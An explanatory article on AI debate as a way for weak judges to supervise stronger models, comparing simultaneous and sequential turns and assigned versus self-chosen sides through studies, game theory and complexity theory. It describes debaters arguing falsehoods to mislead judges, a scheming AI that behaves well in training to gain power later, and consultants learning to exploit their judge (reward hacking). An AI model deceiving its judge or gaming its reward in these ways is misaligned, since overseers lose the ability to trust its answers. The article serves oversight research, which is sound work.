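# Turn order and choice of side in AI debate: simultaneous, sequential and open protocols

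## How AI debate works, and the two design choices

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for the supervisor to check alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, who is a person or a less capable AI model, decides which of them wins. The verdict may give the judge an answer that the judge could not have reached unaided, and it may also serve as a reward for training the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, set out the idea.

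Before an AI debate starts, the organizer must decide whether the debaters speak at the same time or in turn, and whether to assign each one an answer to defend or let it choose. Published studies differ on both choices, and few vary one while holding the other fixed.

A second literature uses "multi-agent debate" to mean groups of models discussing a shared task to solve it better. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 such studies. Debate as a method of supervision instead sets two sides against each other and is meant to help the judge.

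### Why a weak judge might want two opponents

A judge can only reward good answers that it recognises. Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how much the human supervisor can do. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as labelling a picture. They cannot perform others, such as controlling a simulated robot to do a backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In a third group of tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find. Rewarding an AI for the judge's approval on these tasks may encourage answers that only look right.

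A second AI that gains whenever the first one loses has a reason to find the flaw and explain it. Its criticism may be wrong or misleading, so the first AI gets to reply, and the exchange continues until the remaining disagreement is about something the judge can check. "AI safety via debate" (2018) compares this with the game of Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a superhuman game-playing program, is good. But if a second copy of AlphaZero plays the best countermove and the two play to the end, the novice can count the score.

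AI debate depends on a claim from Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. Where the claim fails, a second debater only gives the judge another persuasive argument to resist.

### The 2018 game, step by step

The simplest version of the game has five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
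3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
5. Each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains the other loses.

The judge in step 4 picks an agent, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Most later experiments ask the judge to pick an answer instead. Picking an agent is equivalent to picking an answer only when the debaters defend different answers.

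Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. If Alice had switched to Hawaii in her second turn, she should have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument through a much larger tree of possible ones. Bob also hears "Alaska" before he says "Bali", an order that the five steps do not specify. Irving and colleagues reason that if Alice names a second-best destination, Bob can win by naming a better one, which only works if he answers after her.

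After training, the developer can stop at step 2 and simply take the agent's answer. The arguments exist to make that answer trustworthy.

The original proposal was sequential and left both agents free to choose their side. The authors stress that neither agent is rewarded for defending a falsehood on instruction, and they hope that two well-trained agents would both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They suggest simultaneous statements as a variant in case moving first or second gives an advantage, but warn that this version may be noisier or harder to learn. Assigned sides also date from this paper, whose small image-classification experiment made one player honest and the other a liar. For tests with human debaters, the authors recommend assigning sides at random, because two people might otherwise both prefer to tell the truth, and the experiment would not show what happens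 to a liar.

### Simultaneous and sequential debate

A round consists of one speech from each debater. In a simultaneous debate, both debaters see only the earlier rounds when they write their speeches. In a sequential debate, the second debater also sees the first debater's speech from the current round.

Suppose the question is whether a passenger who reaches the harbour at six on a Tuesday in September can still get to the island that evening. The two debaters, Alice and Bob, have the ferry timetable, but the judge does not. Alice argues yes, Bob argues no, and each speaks twice.

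If they speak in turn, Alice might open by citing the seven o'clock boat. Bob reads this and replies that a footnote restricts that boat to Saturdays. Alice answers that the footnote applies only from October. Bob has the last speech, and he may use it to make a new claim, such as that evening boats take only passengers with a booking. Alice has no turn left to answer this claim, whether or not it is true.

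If they speak simultaneously, Bob writes his first speech without knowing that Alice will bring up the seven o'clock boat. He can guess that she will and attack it in advance, or he can make a different argument and save the footnote for round two. In round two, each replies to the other's first speech, but neither can respond to what the other is writing in that round.

| Speech | What the debater has seen, simultaneous | What the debater has seen, sequential |
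|---|---|---|
| Alice, round 1 | The question | The question |
| Bob, round 1 | The question | The question and Alice's first speech |
| Alice, round 2 | Both first speeches | Both first speeches |
| Bob, round 2 | Both first speeches | Both first speeches and Alice's second |

Alice's rows are identical in the two columns because the timing changes only what Bob knows when he writes. It may well change what Alice says, though, since she can expect an immediate reply in the sequential debate. One closing speech goes unanswered in the sequential debate, compared with two in the simultaneous one.

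A second-speaker advantage is a higher win rate for the debater who speaks second, whichever answer that debater defends. It is easy to confuse with positional bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer or argument because of where it appears in the text. Positional bias can also affect simultaneous debates, because the speeches still have to appear in some order. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) puts Alice's speech above Bob's in both simultaneous and sequential debates. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) has the model judge every simultaneous debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time, so that a preference for one position cancels out. Sequential debates can't be swapped this way because, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing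 in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out, Bob's speeches reply to Alice's and the exchange stops making sense if his come first.

### Who picks the answer

In an assigned debate, the experimenter tells each debater which answer to defend. With two possible answers, one debater always has to defend the wrong one. Bob, for example, may have to argue that the boat does not run even though he has read the timetable and knows that it does.

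In an open debate one debater, the protagonist, chooses an answer, and the other, the antagonist, must oppose it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) introduced this format, arguing that it comes closer to how developers might use debate in training. Rather than run new debates, they asked the debater model each question directly, then went back to their existing debates, in which sides had been assigned, and labelled as protagonist whichever debater had been given the model's answer. The protagonist's "choice" was therefore the model's ordinary answer to the question, not a side picked with winning in mind.

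In a fully open debate, as in the 2018 game, both debaters choose their answers freely and may choose the same one. If they do, the judge needs a way to name a winner other than picking between answers. Kenton and colleagues (2024) list this format as future work.

Experimenters compare debate with simpler arrangements. In consultancy, a single AI argues for an assigned answer to a judge who may ask it questions, and the experimenter usually makes that answer the right one half the time. This even split is deliberately harsh, to imitate training on human feedback when people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The same paper acknowledges that it also makes consultancy a rather easy baseline to beat. Open consultancy lets the AI choose which answer to argue for, which is closer to what an ordinary chatbot does. In direct answering, the judge hears no argument at all. If judges do no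 better under a protocol than with direct answering, the protocol has not helped them, even if it beats consultancy.

Experiments also differ in what makes the judge "weaker". Khan and colleagues give the debaters a short story but show the judge only the passages they quote. Other experimenters let everyone see the same material and use a less capable model as judge.

### Judge accuracy and win rate

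Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. Win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer, right or wrong. Khan and colleagues write the win rate of debater 1 over N questions as

ω₁ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{J(qᵢ, aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂) = aᵢ₁}

where qᵢ is a question, aᵢ₁ and aᵢ₂ are the answers of the two debaters, J is the judge's pick, and the bracket counts 1 when the judge picks debater 1's answer and 0 otherwise. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, they then swap the answers between the debaters and average the two results. They measure judge accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model.

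The second speaker's win rate and the judge's accuracy can't be inferred from each other. For example, three judges could each decide a set of assigned debates in which the second speaker has the correct answer half the time. The first judge always finds the truth, so accuracy is 100% and the second speaker wins 50% of the debates. The second judge tosses a coin, which gives about the same win rate but only about 50% accuracy. The third always sides with whoever spoke last, which also gives 50% accuracy but raises the second speaker's win rate to 100%.

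In open debate, if the protagonist chooses correctly on 80 out of 100 questions, a judge who always agrees with it scores 80% accuracy without any discernment. Kenton and colleagues (2024) therefore also report accuracy separately for questions where the protagonist chose correctly and questions where it chose incorrectly.

Win rate is practical because it can be computed without knowing the right answer. This makes it the only one of the two measures available for moral dilemmas and other subjective questions, such as those Carro and colleagues (2025) used. It is also the reward a debater receives in training.

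### Prompted debaters and trained debaters

In most of the experiments, researchers prompt existing models to debate without training them on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that this inference-only setup is a proxy, since the theoretical guarantee of accurate supervision applies only to debaters whose training on the judge's signal has converged. A prompted model argues as its earlier training shaped it to, and because that training usually rewarded honesty, among other things, the model may be at a disadvantage when it has to defend a falsehood. A model rewarded for winning many thousands of debates may have learned how to mislead its particular judge. Inference-only results on turn order or choice of side can therefore show how a judge responds to current models under a given format, but they are much weaker evidence of what models would learn from training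 in that format.

In best-of-N sampling, the debater writes N versions of a speech, and a model selects the one most likely to persuade. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) propose this method as a stand-in for training, though they expect some differences. One difference follows from the procedure, since selection can only choose among speeches that the model already produces.

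### Formats of the main studies

The earlier experiments mostly used reading comprehension and assigned sides. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used human debaters and mixed simultaneous and sequential turns. According to *NYU Debate Training Update* (samarnesen, 2024), the debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's and then spoke in turn, although Carro and colleagues (2025) class the study as simultaneous. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training model debaters that gave one speech each. The New York University project that samarnesen describes also trained models to debate with one speech each, and it led to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024).

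Several studies from 2026 have one model propose its own answer and another criticise it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trains both roles, while *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) does not study training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses only simultaneous speeches and assigned sides, and includes 507 decisions from human judges.

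Only two of the studies below ran both simultaneous and sequential debates. In one, by Carro and colleagues (2025), the choice of side changed along with the timing. A debater picked its position in the sequential debates, but each model argued both positions in the simultaneous ones. A difference in results between the two formats could come from either change.

| Study | Timing | Who picks the side | Judge | Debaters trained? |
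|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, proposal | Sequential; simultaneous as a variant | Each debater | Person | Yes, in the proposal |
| Irving and colleagues, image experiment | Sequential | Experimenter | Image classifier | No; search over moves |
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | Simultaneous openings, then sequential | Experimenter | People | No |
| Radhakrishnan (2023) | Simultaneous, one speech each | Experimenter | Model | Yes |
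| Khan and colleagues | Simultaneous | Experimenter | Models and people | No; best-of-N |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Both | Experimenter; protagonist by relabelling | Models | No |
| samarnesen | Simultaneous, one speech each | Experimenter | Model | Yes |
| Carro and colleagues (2025) | Both | One debater if sequential; experimenter if simultaneous | Model | No |
| Elasky and colleagues | Sequential: answer, critique | Proposer | Weaker models | No |
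| Gould and colleagues | Sequential: answer, critique, optional rebuttal | Proposer | Weaker models | No; best-of-N |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Sequential: answer, critique, optional rebuttal | Proposer | Weaker model | Yes |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Simultaneous | Experimenter | People and models | No |

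## What game theory and complexity theory say about turn order

### How many replies each debater gets

A debater can answer a speech only after reading it, so the timing of the speeches determines how many of the opponent's speeches each side can answer. In a simultaneous debate of N rounds, each debater answers the opponent's first N − 1 speeches, leaving both closing speeches unanswered. In a sequential debate of the same length, the first speaker also answers N − 1 speeches, but the second speaker answers all N, so only the second speaker's closing speech goes unanswered.

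With N = 1, simultaneous debaters never reply to each other, while in a sequential debate only the second speaker replies, once. With N = 3, the length that Carro and colleagues used, simultaneous debaters reply twice each. In a sequential debate of that length, the first speaker replies twice and the second replies three times.

The extra reply matters less as debates get longer, since ten replies against nine is closer to parity than one against none. The advantage of having the last word doesn't shrink in the same way, because the final speech goes unanswered however many rounds came before it. Carro and colleagues say both features give the second speaker an unjustified advantage, and they found a bias towards that debater. Irving and colleagues suggest checking whether a debate has run long enough by asking the judge for an opinion after different speeches. If each speech near the end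 still swings the judge to the other side, the verdict depends on where the debate happened to stop.

### A game with two arguments and two rebuttals

Counting replies treats them all as equally useful. To see how much one reply can matter, suppose the honest debater, who defends the correct answer, has two arguments, A1 and A2. The liar has two rebuttals. R1 defeats only A1, and R2 defeats only A2. The honest debater has room for one argument and the liar for one rebuttal, and the judge sides with the honest debater unless the rebuttal defeats the argument.

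If the honest debater speaks first, the liar always wins by picking the rebuttal that fits the argument. If the honest debater speaks second, the liar has to attack an argument before it is made, and the honest debater always wins by using the argument that the liar didn't attack.

If they speak at the same time, both have to guess. Suppose the honest debater uses A1 with probability p. It then wins with probability 1 − p against R1 and p against R2. The liar will choose whichever rebuttal gives the honest debater the lower chance, so the honest debater's best choice is p = 1/2, which wins half the time. The liar can keep it from doing better by using each rebuttal half the time. The honest debater's chance of winning is therefore 0, 1/2 or 1, depending only on the timing.

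This seems to clash with a basic theorem of game theory, John von Neumann's minmax theorem for zero-sum games. Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, state what it implies for turn order: even if the players moved one after the other, the last to move would have no advantage. If W is the honest debater's chance of winning,

max_P min_Q W(P, Q) = min_Q max_P W(P, Q) = v

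But P and Q are mixed strategies, meaning the probabilities with which each player gives its possible speeches. The theorem describes a first player who announces that it will toss a coin between A1 and A2 but hides the result until the other player has moved. Knowing about the coin does not help the liar, but in a sequential debate the liar also reads the speech that the toss selected.

With a fixed judge and perfect play on both sides, the honest debater's chance of winning is no higher when it speaks first than when both sides speak simultaneously, and no lower when it speaks second, because a perfect player can always ignore extra information. Irving and colleagues apply this reasoning to their image experiment, in which the players take turns revealing pixels to the classifier. If the first player had a winning strategy, the second could use it too by ignoring the move just made. Turn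 order makes no difference if the honest debater has an argument that no rebuttal defeats, because the liar gains nothing from hearing it in advance.

Turn order can thus decide who wins a particular debate. It may still leave judge accuracy unchanged, because an experimenter can let the honest debater speak first in half of the debates. In the two-argument game, the sequential average is then (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2, the same as for simultaneous debate. With three arguments and three rebuttals, the result can go either way:

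| Game | Honest debater first | Simultaneous | Honest debater second | Average of the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two arguments; each rebuttal defeats one | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Three arguments; each rebuttal defeats one | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Three arguments; each rebuttal defeats a different two | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |

So no format is best in general in game theory, even for perfect players. In these examples, simultaneous debate does better when false rebuttals are narrow, and sequential debate does better when they are broad.

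### What another turn changes

In the two-argument game, the liar's rebuttals work because nobody answers them. Suppose that the honest debater may speak again and that both rebuttals are false, with correction C1 refuting R1 and C2 refuting R2. An honest debater who speaks first then wins every time instead of losing every time, because the debate runs A1, R1, C1. If the rebuttals were sound, the extra turn would not help, because a debater who switches arguments loses under the rules of the 2018 game.

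Two simultaneous rounds also save the honest debater from losing here. The honest debater opens with A1 and sends C1 in the second round, whether or not the liar has used R1 yet, because R1 is the only rebuttal that can hurt A1. This assumes the judge credits a correction that arrives before the error or at the same time.

The honest debater's position is worse if A1 has two possible rebuttals, each false but each needing its own correction, and the closing speech has room for only one correction. The liar can say something vague in round one and keep its rebuttal for round two. With simultaneous speeches, the honest debater has to guess which correction it will need, and wins half the time. With two sequential rounds, it wins if it speaks second and loses if it speaks first, because the liar can then wait to see which correction it gives. These are the same three values as before, one round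 later. Longer debates help the honest side if the liar runs out of plausible objections before the debate ends, or if one speech can answer all the remaining ones.

Irving and colleagues suggest two remedies for a turn-order advantage besides simultaneous speeches. The agents can debate each question twice, swapping the order, after which the judge decides who did better overall. This is fair to both agents but doubles what the judge has to read. The other remedy borrows *komi* from Go, where the second player receives 6.5 extra points to make up for moving second. It would need a judge who gives graded scores, and they are unsure how to ask for them. They add that noisy win-or-lose verdicts could serve the same purpose if the noise is large enough relative to the advantage.

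### Alternating debate and PSPACE

Complexity theory studies which questions a judge with limited computing power can settle with help from debaters who have unlimited computing power. The judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters are called provers, and one argues for yes and the other for no. Each debate format corresponds to a complexity class, the set of yes-or-no questions the judge can settle under that format when both provers play perfectly.

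| Format | Class | What the class means for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| No speeches | P | The judge can find the answer alone |
| One speech by one prover | NP | If the answer is yes, a proof exists that the judge can check |
| One speech each, yes-prover first | Σ₂P | Yes means that some opening survives every reply |
| One speech each, no-prover first | Π₂P | Yes means that every opening has a successful reply |
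| One speech each, simultaneous | S₂P | Whichever prover is right has a speech that no opposing speech defeats |
| Polynomially many speeches, in turn | PSPACE | The judge can settle anything computable in a modest amount of memory, however long the computation |
| Polynomially many private exchanges with each prover | EXP | The judge can settle anything computable in exponential time |

Irving and colleagues connect turns with logical quantifiers. Let H(q, x, y) be the judge's verdict on question q after speeches x and y, with 1 for yes. If Alice argues for yes and speaks first, she can win exactly when

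∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

or in words, when there is a speech x such that for every reply y the judge decides for yes. A third speech adds another "there is", a fourth adds another "for every", and so on. A fixed number n of speeches gives the class ΣₙP. If the number of speeches may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE.

The order of the quantifiers in a statement corresponds to the turn order, and swapping them can make a true statement false. In the two-argument game, the honest debater wins when the argument and the rebuttal have different numbers. For every rebuttal there is an argument with a different number, so the honest debater can always win by moving second. Moving first doesn't guarantee a win, because no single argument has a different number from every rebuttal.

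The link between alternating games and PSPACE is much older than AI debate. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, credits it to a 1981 paper by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer. In their model, two players with unlimited computing power take turns writing messages that everyone can read, and a polynomial-time referee then reads the whole transcript and names the winner. Feigenbaum's survey also shows that the class is still PSPACE if one player moves at random. The same is true if the referee reads only a constant number of bits from the transcript, provided that the players encode their moves suitably and the referee may choose at random where to look.

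Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to a very large number x. Alice states how many there are up to x and up to x/2, which also fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, Bob points again, and they continue until a single number remains. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that one number. If x has 1,000 binary digits, this takes about 1,000 halvings, whereas testing every number up to x would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ checks.

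Bob has to read Alice's figures before he can do his part. A simultaneous debate can still reproduce the exchange in twice as many rounds if the judge ignores Bob's speeches in odd rounds and Alice's in even rounds. So when speeches are public and there are enough rounds, simultaneous debate can settle every question that sequential debate can. The two formats differ in power when there are few rounds, as is usually the case in experiments.

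### One simultaneous exchange and S₂P

Canetti introduced the class S₂P, as did Russell and Sundaram independently. It covers the questions that a single simultaneous exchange can settle with certainty. If R(q, y, z) is the judge's verdict on speech y from the yes-prover and speech z from the no-prover, two conditions have to hold:

- when the answer is yes, ∃y ∀z R(q, y, z) = 1
- when the answer is no, ∃z ∀y R(q, y, z) = 0

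*Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) calls the winning speech "irrefutable" and stresses that it may depend on the question but has to work regardless of what the other prover sends.

A prover with an irrefutable speech wins whether it speaks first, second or at the same time as its opponent, so every question in S₂P is also in both Σ₂P and Π₂P. It is doubtful that every question in both of those classes is in S₂P. If the answer is no and the yes-prover speaks first, the no-prover needs a successful reply to every opening, but it can use a different reply each time. If the two spoke simultaneously, it would need a single speech that defeats every opening. Similarly, the liar in the two-argument game has a rebuttal for each argument but none that defeats both.

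Russell and Sundaram (1998), in the journal version of *Symmetric alternation captures BPP*, give some evidence that S₂P is smaller than the set of questions common to Σ₂P and Π₂P. They construct an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers certain queries in one step, and show that the two classes differ for machines that can use it. The result assumes that the machines make only a restricted, "positive" kind of query, and it does not prove that the classes differ without an oracle. If they do differ, some questions can be settled by a judge who hears only one speech from each side in turn, in either order, but not by a judge who hears both speeches at once.

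A simultaneous exchange is still powerful. *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP* (Russell and Sundaram, 1995) proves that S₂P contains MA, the class of questions for which a single prover can supply a proof that a judge checks with the help of coin tosses. Cai (2007) gives an upper limit by proving that S₂P lies inside a class called ZPP^NP, a result Fortnow and colleagues derive again by another route. This means a judge could answer any question in S₂P without debate if it had a device that instantly solves NP problems, some random bits, and permission to give up occasionally and try again.

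Fortnow and colleagues also consider games in which neither side has an irrefutable speech but one side has a clear advantage. Each prover sends a list of speeches instead of one, and the judge tries every speech on one list against every speech on the other and counts the wins. The list approximates a mixed strategy, and if each side has at most n possible speeches, about ln(n)/(2ε²) entries are enough to get within ε of the best achievable result. With a million possible speeches and ε = 0.1, that is 691 entries, and squaring the number of possible speeches doubles the list. The method works only if the game's value is clearly above or below a threshold known in advance. With a threshold of 1/2, it can't decide the two-argument game, whose value is exactly 1/2.

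### Games with private messages

In most AI debates, each debater can read what the other has said, at least in earlier rounds. Complexity theorists have also studied refereed games, in which the judge questions the provers separately and neither prover sees the other's exchanges with the judge. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (Gutoski and Watrous, 2004) defines a turn in such a game as a message from the judge to one prover followed by that prover's response.

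With polynomially many turns, refereed games can settle exactly the questions in EXP. Gutoski and Watrous credit Feige and Kilian's *Making Games Short* with showing that such games can settle everything in EXP, and Koller and Megiddo with showing that they can't go beyond it. Feige and Kilian also proved that one turn for each prover, played in parallel, is enough for PSPACE. To reach PSPACE, a public alternating debate needs a number of speeches that grows with the length of the question.

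Authors differ on what counts as one turn or round. Gutoski and Wu (2010), in *Parallel approximation of min-max problems*, count the judge's question and the prover's answer as two turns, while Feige and Kilian count them as one round. If each prover sends one message without being asked anything, the class is essentially S₂P with a judge who may toss coins.

Gutoski and Wu also study turn order, using a "double interactive proof" in which the judge finishes questioning the yes-prover before saying anything to the no-prover. If the judge may exchange polynomially many messages with each side, these games settle exactly the questions in PSPACE. The game is lopsided, but letting the no-prover go first leaves this class unchanged and affects only how the judge has to conduct the questioning.

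If EXP is larger than PSPACE, which nobody has proved, the extra power comes from going back and forth between the provers. Gutoski and Wu show this by restricting the judge to random questions, with no other source of randomness. Such questions cannot depend on the other prover's answers, so the judge loses nothing by finishing with one prover before turning to the other, and the game drops back to PSPACE. To use the full power of a refereed game, a judge has to turn one prover's answers into questions for the other without revealing too much, which demands far more of the judge than reading a transcript.

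### Why perfect play does not settle the choice of format

Irving and colleagues proved that for each problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that perfect play in a debate gives the right answer. But an AI developer usually has to use the people or models available as judges, and they may misread a correct argument. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only".

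The theorems also assume that the provers find the best speech whenever one exists. Finding it can be harder than answering the question, even when each prover gives only one speech. According to Fortnow (2025), deciding an S₂P question lies within ZPP^NP, but finding the winning speech is as hard as any search problem in TFNP^NP, where a solution always exists and an NP solver is enough to check it. If finding were no harder than deciding, all questions in both Σ₂P and Π₂P would fall within ZPP^NP, which nobody has shown. An honest model may therefore reach the right answer and still miss the argument that would prove it. Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system will play optimally, and they call their hope that nearly optimal debaters would also be honest "far from a solid argument". Some recursive protocols instead assume that debaters have limited computing power.

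The range of questions a debate can settle also depends on how much the chance of winning must differ between yes and no answers. Feigenbaum distinguishes an exact standard, under which the yes-prover wins at least half the time if the answer is yes and less than half if it is no, from an approximate standard, which sets those thresholds at no less than 2/3 and no more than 1/3. With one private exchange per prover, the exact standard gives EXP and the approximate one only PSPACE. The answers to the additional questions depend on tiny differences in the chance of winning. Telling a 50% win rate from 49.9% takes roughly a million debates, so a developer could rarely use that extra power.

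Debaters' mistakes can shrink the gap that theory predicts between speaking first and speaking second. In the two-argument game with perfect play, the honest debater never wins when it speaks first and always wins when it speaks second. If the second speaker picks the wrong response in 30% of debates, the honest debater wins 30% of the time when it speaks first and 70% when it speaks second, so the gap falls from 100 percentage points to 40.

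An imperfect judge can make turn order matter even where the theory predicts it won't. For example, turn order should not matter if the honest debater has an irrefutable argument. But if the judge sides with the last speaker in 20% of debates regardless of content, the honest debater wins 80% of the time when it speaks first and 100% when it speaks second. Simultaneous speeches would remove this effect only if the judge had no positional bias.

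## What a debater gains by choosing its own side

The previous section treated each debater's side as fixed. If a debater can pick its own answer, the reward for winning also affects which answer it picks, and it gains by picking the true answer only when that answer wins more often. The simplest case is open consultancy, in which the AI has no opponent.

### Roger's argument for open consultancy

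Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, considers an AI that knows more than the judge and may be scheming, meaning that it behaves well in training only to gain power later. Letting such a model choose what to argue for sounds unwise. Roger argues that it can work if the developer trains the model to be as convincing as possible:

1. The AI picks one of two answers.
2. It writes a justification.
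3. The judge reads both and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. The AI's reward is this estimate.

In assigned consultancy, a coin toss decides which answer the consultant argues for. After training, an assigned consultant still argues for a random answer to each new question, and the developer follows the judge's verdict. An open consultant gives its own answer, and the developer simply accepts it.

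Let c_T be how strongly the best available argument for the true answer would persuade the judge, and let c_F be the same for the false answer. Given both values, an AI that maximizes its reward picks the true answer exactly when c_T > c_F, whether or not it has a preference for the truth.

Suppose the judge accepts each argument with a probability equal to its convincingness. An assigned consultant defends the truth half the time, so the judge's accuracy is

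½c_T + ½(1 − c_F) = ½ + ½(c_T − c_F)

This is better than chance under the same condition, c_T > c_F, but usually not by much.

| c_T | c_F | Accuracy, assigned consultancy | Accuracy, open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | Depends on what the AI prefers |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% | 0% |

Free choice therefore amplifies any difference in convincingness, whether it favors the right answer or the wrong one. In the middle row, a scheming AI could give the wrong answer every time without being penalized, while assigned consultancy would still be right half the time. Roger accepts this, but replies that a developer who knew the judge could not tell the arguments apart should have tossed a coin instead of consulting an AI.

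### A noisy judge

How a judge reacts to an argument is partly luck. Roger models this by drawing the two convincingness scores from normal distributions with standard deviation s, centred on +e for the true answer and −e for the false one. The scores can be negative, so they are not probabilities. The true answer is more convincing on average, but e is much smaller than s, for example e = 0.1s.

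In a debate, the judge picks whichever answer got the higher score. The difference between the scores has mean 2e and standard deviation √2·s, so the truth wins with probability

Φ(2e / (√2·s)) = Φ(0.141) ≈ 0.56

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An open consultant that knows only the two means expects a score of +e for the truth and −e for the falsehood. It picks the truth every time, and is right on 100% of questions where debate gets 56%.

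Roger makes three assumptions, which he calls somewhat unrealistic:

- The noise in the two scores is independent.
- The AI cannot predict the noise.
- Putting the two arguments side by side does not change how convincing either one is.

The AI must also have learned which mean is higher. With a gap of only 0.2s, it would need roughly 200 judged arguments on each side before the gap reached two standard errors, which is not many for a training run.

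Debate works better when the judge's scores for the two debaters are correlated rather than independent. If a judge is generous or harsh towards both debaters alike, that part of the noise cancels out when the judge compares them. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two scores, the debater arguing for the truth wins 67% of debates, compared with 56% when the scores are independent.

Open consultancy becomes less reliable even if the second assumption fails only slightly. If the consultant can foresee 1% of the variance in each score, it will sometimes detect that the false answer is likely to score better, and it picks the truth only 92% of the time. This falls to 67% if it can foresee 10% of the variance, and to 56%, the same as debate, if it can foresee everything. The consultant's reliability therefore depends on being unable to predict the judge's quirks, and training on that judge's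 scores will tend to make it better at predicting them. Kenton and colleagues (2026), for instance, found that a single model rewarded for its own answers learned to exploit its judge, and that training it against a critic slowed this down.

Comparing 56% with 100% is also somewhat lopsided, because the 56% is the accuracy of single verdicts, while the 100% is the accuracy of a choice the AI makes after learning from many verdicts. Debate can produce that kind of choice too. A model trained to predict who would win a debate would learn that the truth wins 56% of the time, and would name the truth on every question. Roger calls this "distilled debate" and lists it as a way to combine the two methods. It still benefits from an opponent pointing out mistakes, but the final answer no longer comes with a debate that a person can read.

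Roger's other example of a noisy judge is one who reads only Spanish. The AI doesn't know this, and must support its answer with quotations from texts in many languages. A Spanish quotation for the true answer makes the judge certain, and anything else leaves the judge at 50%. If 2% of the texts are in Spanish, debate gives the right answer on that 2% and on half of the rest, or 51% in total. The open consultant sees only that true answers earn slightly more on average (0.51 against 0.50). Since it can't tell which texts the judge will understand, it always argues for the truth.

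### Reasoning before committing to a side

Assigned sides can also discourage a debater from working out the answer. Roger gives the example of a mathematical statement that only a long calculation can settle, with a result that nobody can predict. Half the time, the calculation will contradict the side the debater was assigned, and the debater then gains nothing by showing it to the judge. It does better to start from the assigned answer and look for something that seems to support it.

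An open consultant can do the calculation first and choose its side afterwards. Roger's variant lets the judge see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer, before the model commits to a side. The judge might even reward a model for starting a calculation whose result isn't obvious, as a sign of good faith.

Julian Michael, first author of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, replied in a comment on Roger's post that debaters could also reason first. The developer could sample many chains of thought, see which answers they reach, and use the reward for winning to train that reasoning. Roger agreed that this is often a good way to find an argument for the correct answer, but thought it might be a terrible way to find one for the wrong answer. A debater on the wrong side who keeps generating calculations until one supports its answer is mostly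 searching for a mistake. It would usually have to justify its answer after the fact, so the judge would see honest reasoning from one side and advocacy from the other.

This resembles another of Roger's hybrids, in which the judge reads an open consultant's reasoning along with two ordinary debaters' arguments. He suspects that on some tasks the consultant's reasoning would be such strong evidence that it would be odd to call the result a debate. The judge still makes the final decision, so more of the noise remains than in open consultancy.

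### Whether convincingness depends on the protocol

Akbir Khan, the first author of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, objected to Roger's third assumption. The same argument can be persuasive when the judge hears it alone and weak when an opponent responds to it, so each answer needs one convincingness score for consultancy and another for debate. In a debate the judge must choose, so the probabilities that the judge accepts each answer add to 1. In consultancy they need not, because the judge hears only one argument at a time and may find both convincing.

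Khan says he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who heard either one alone might accept it. If the judge heard both, an opponent could point out the faulty step in the argument that it is rational. Suppose the judge accepts the true argument 80% of the time and the false one 85% of the time when hearing each alone, but the truth wins 90% of debates. An open consultant would choose the false answer, while a debater free to choose its side would choose the true one, even with the same judge and arguments.

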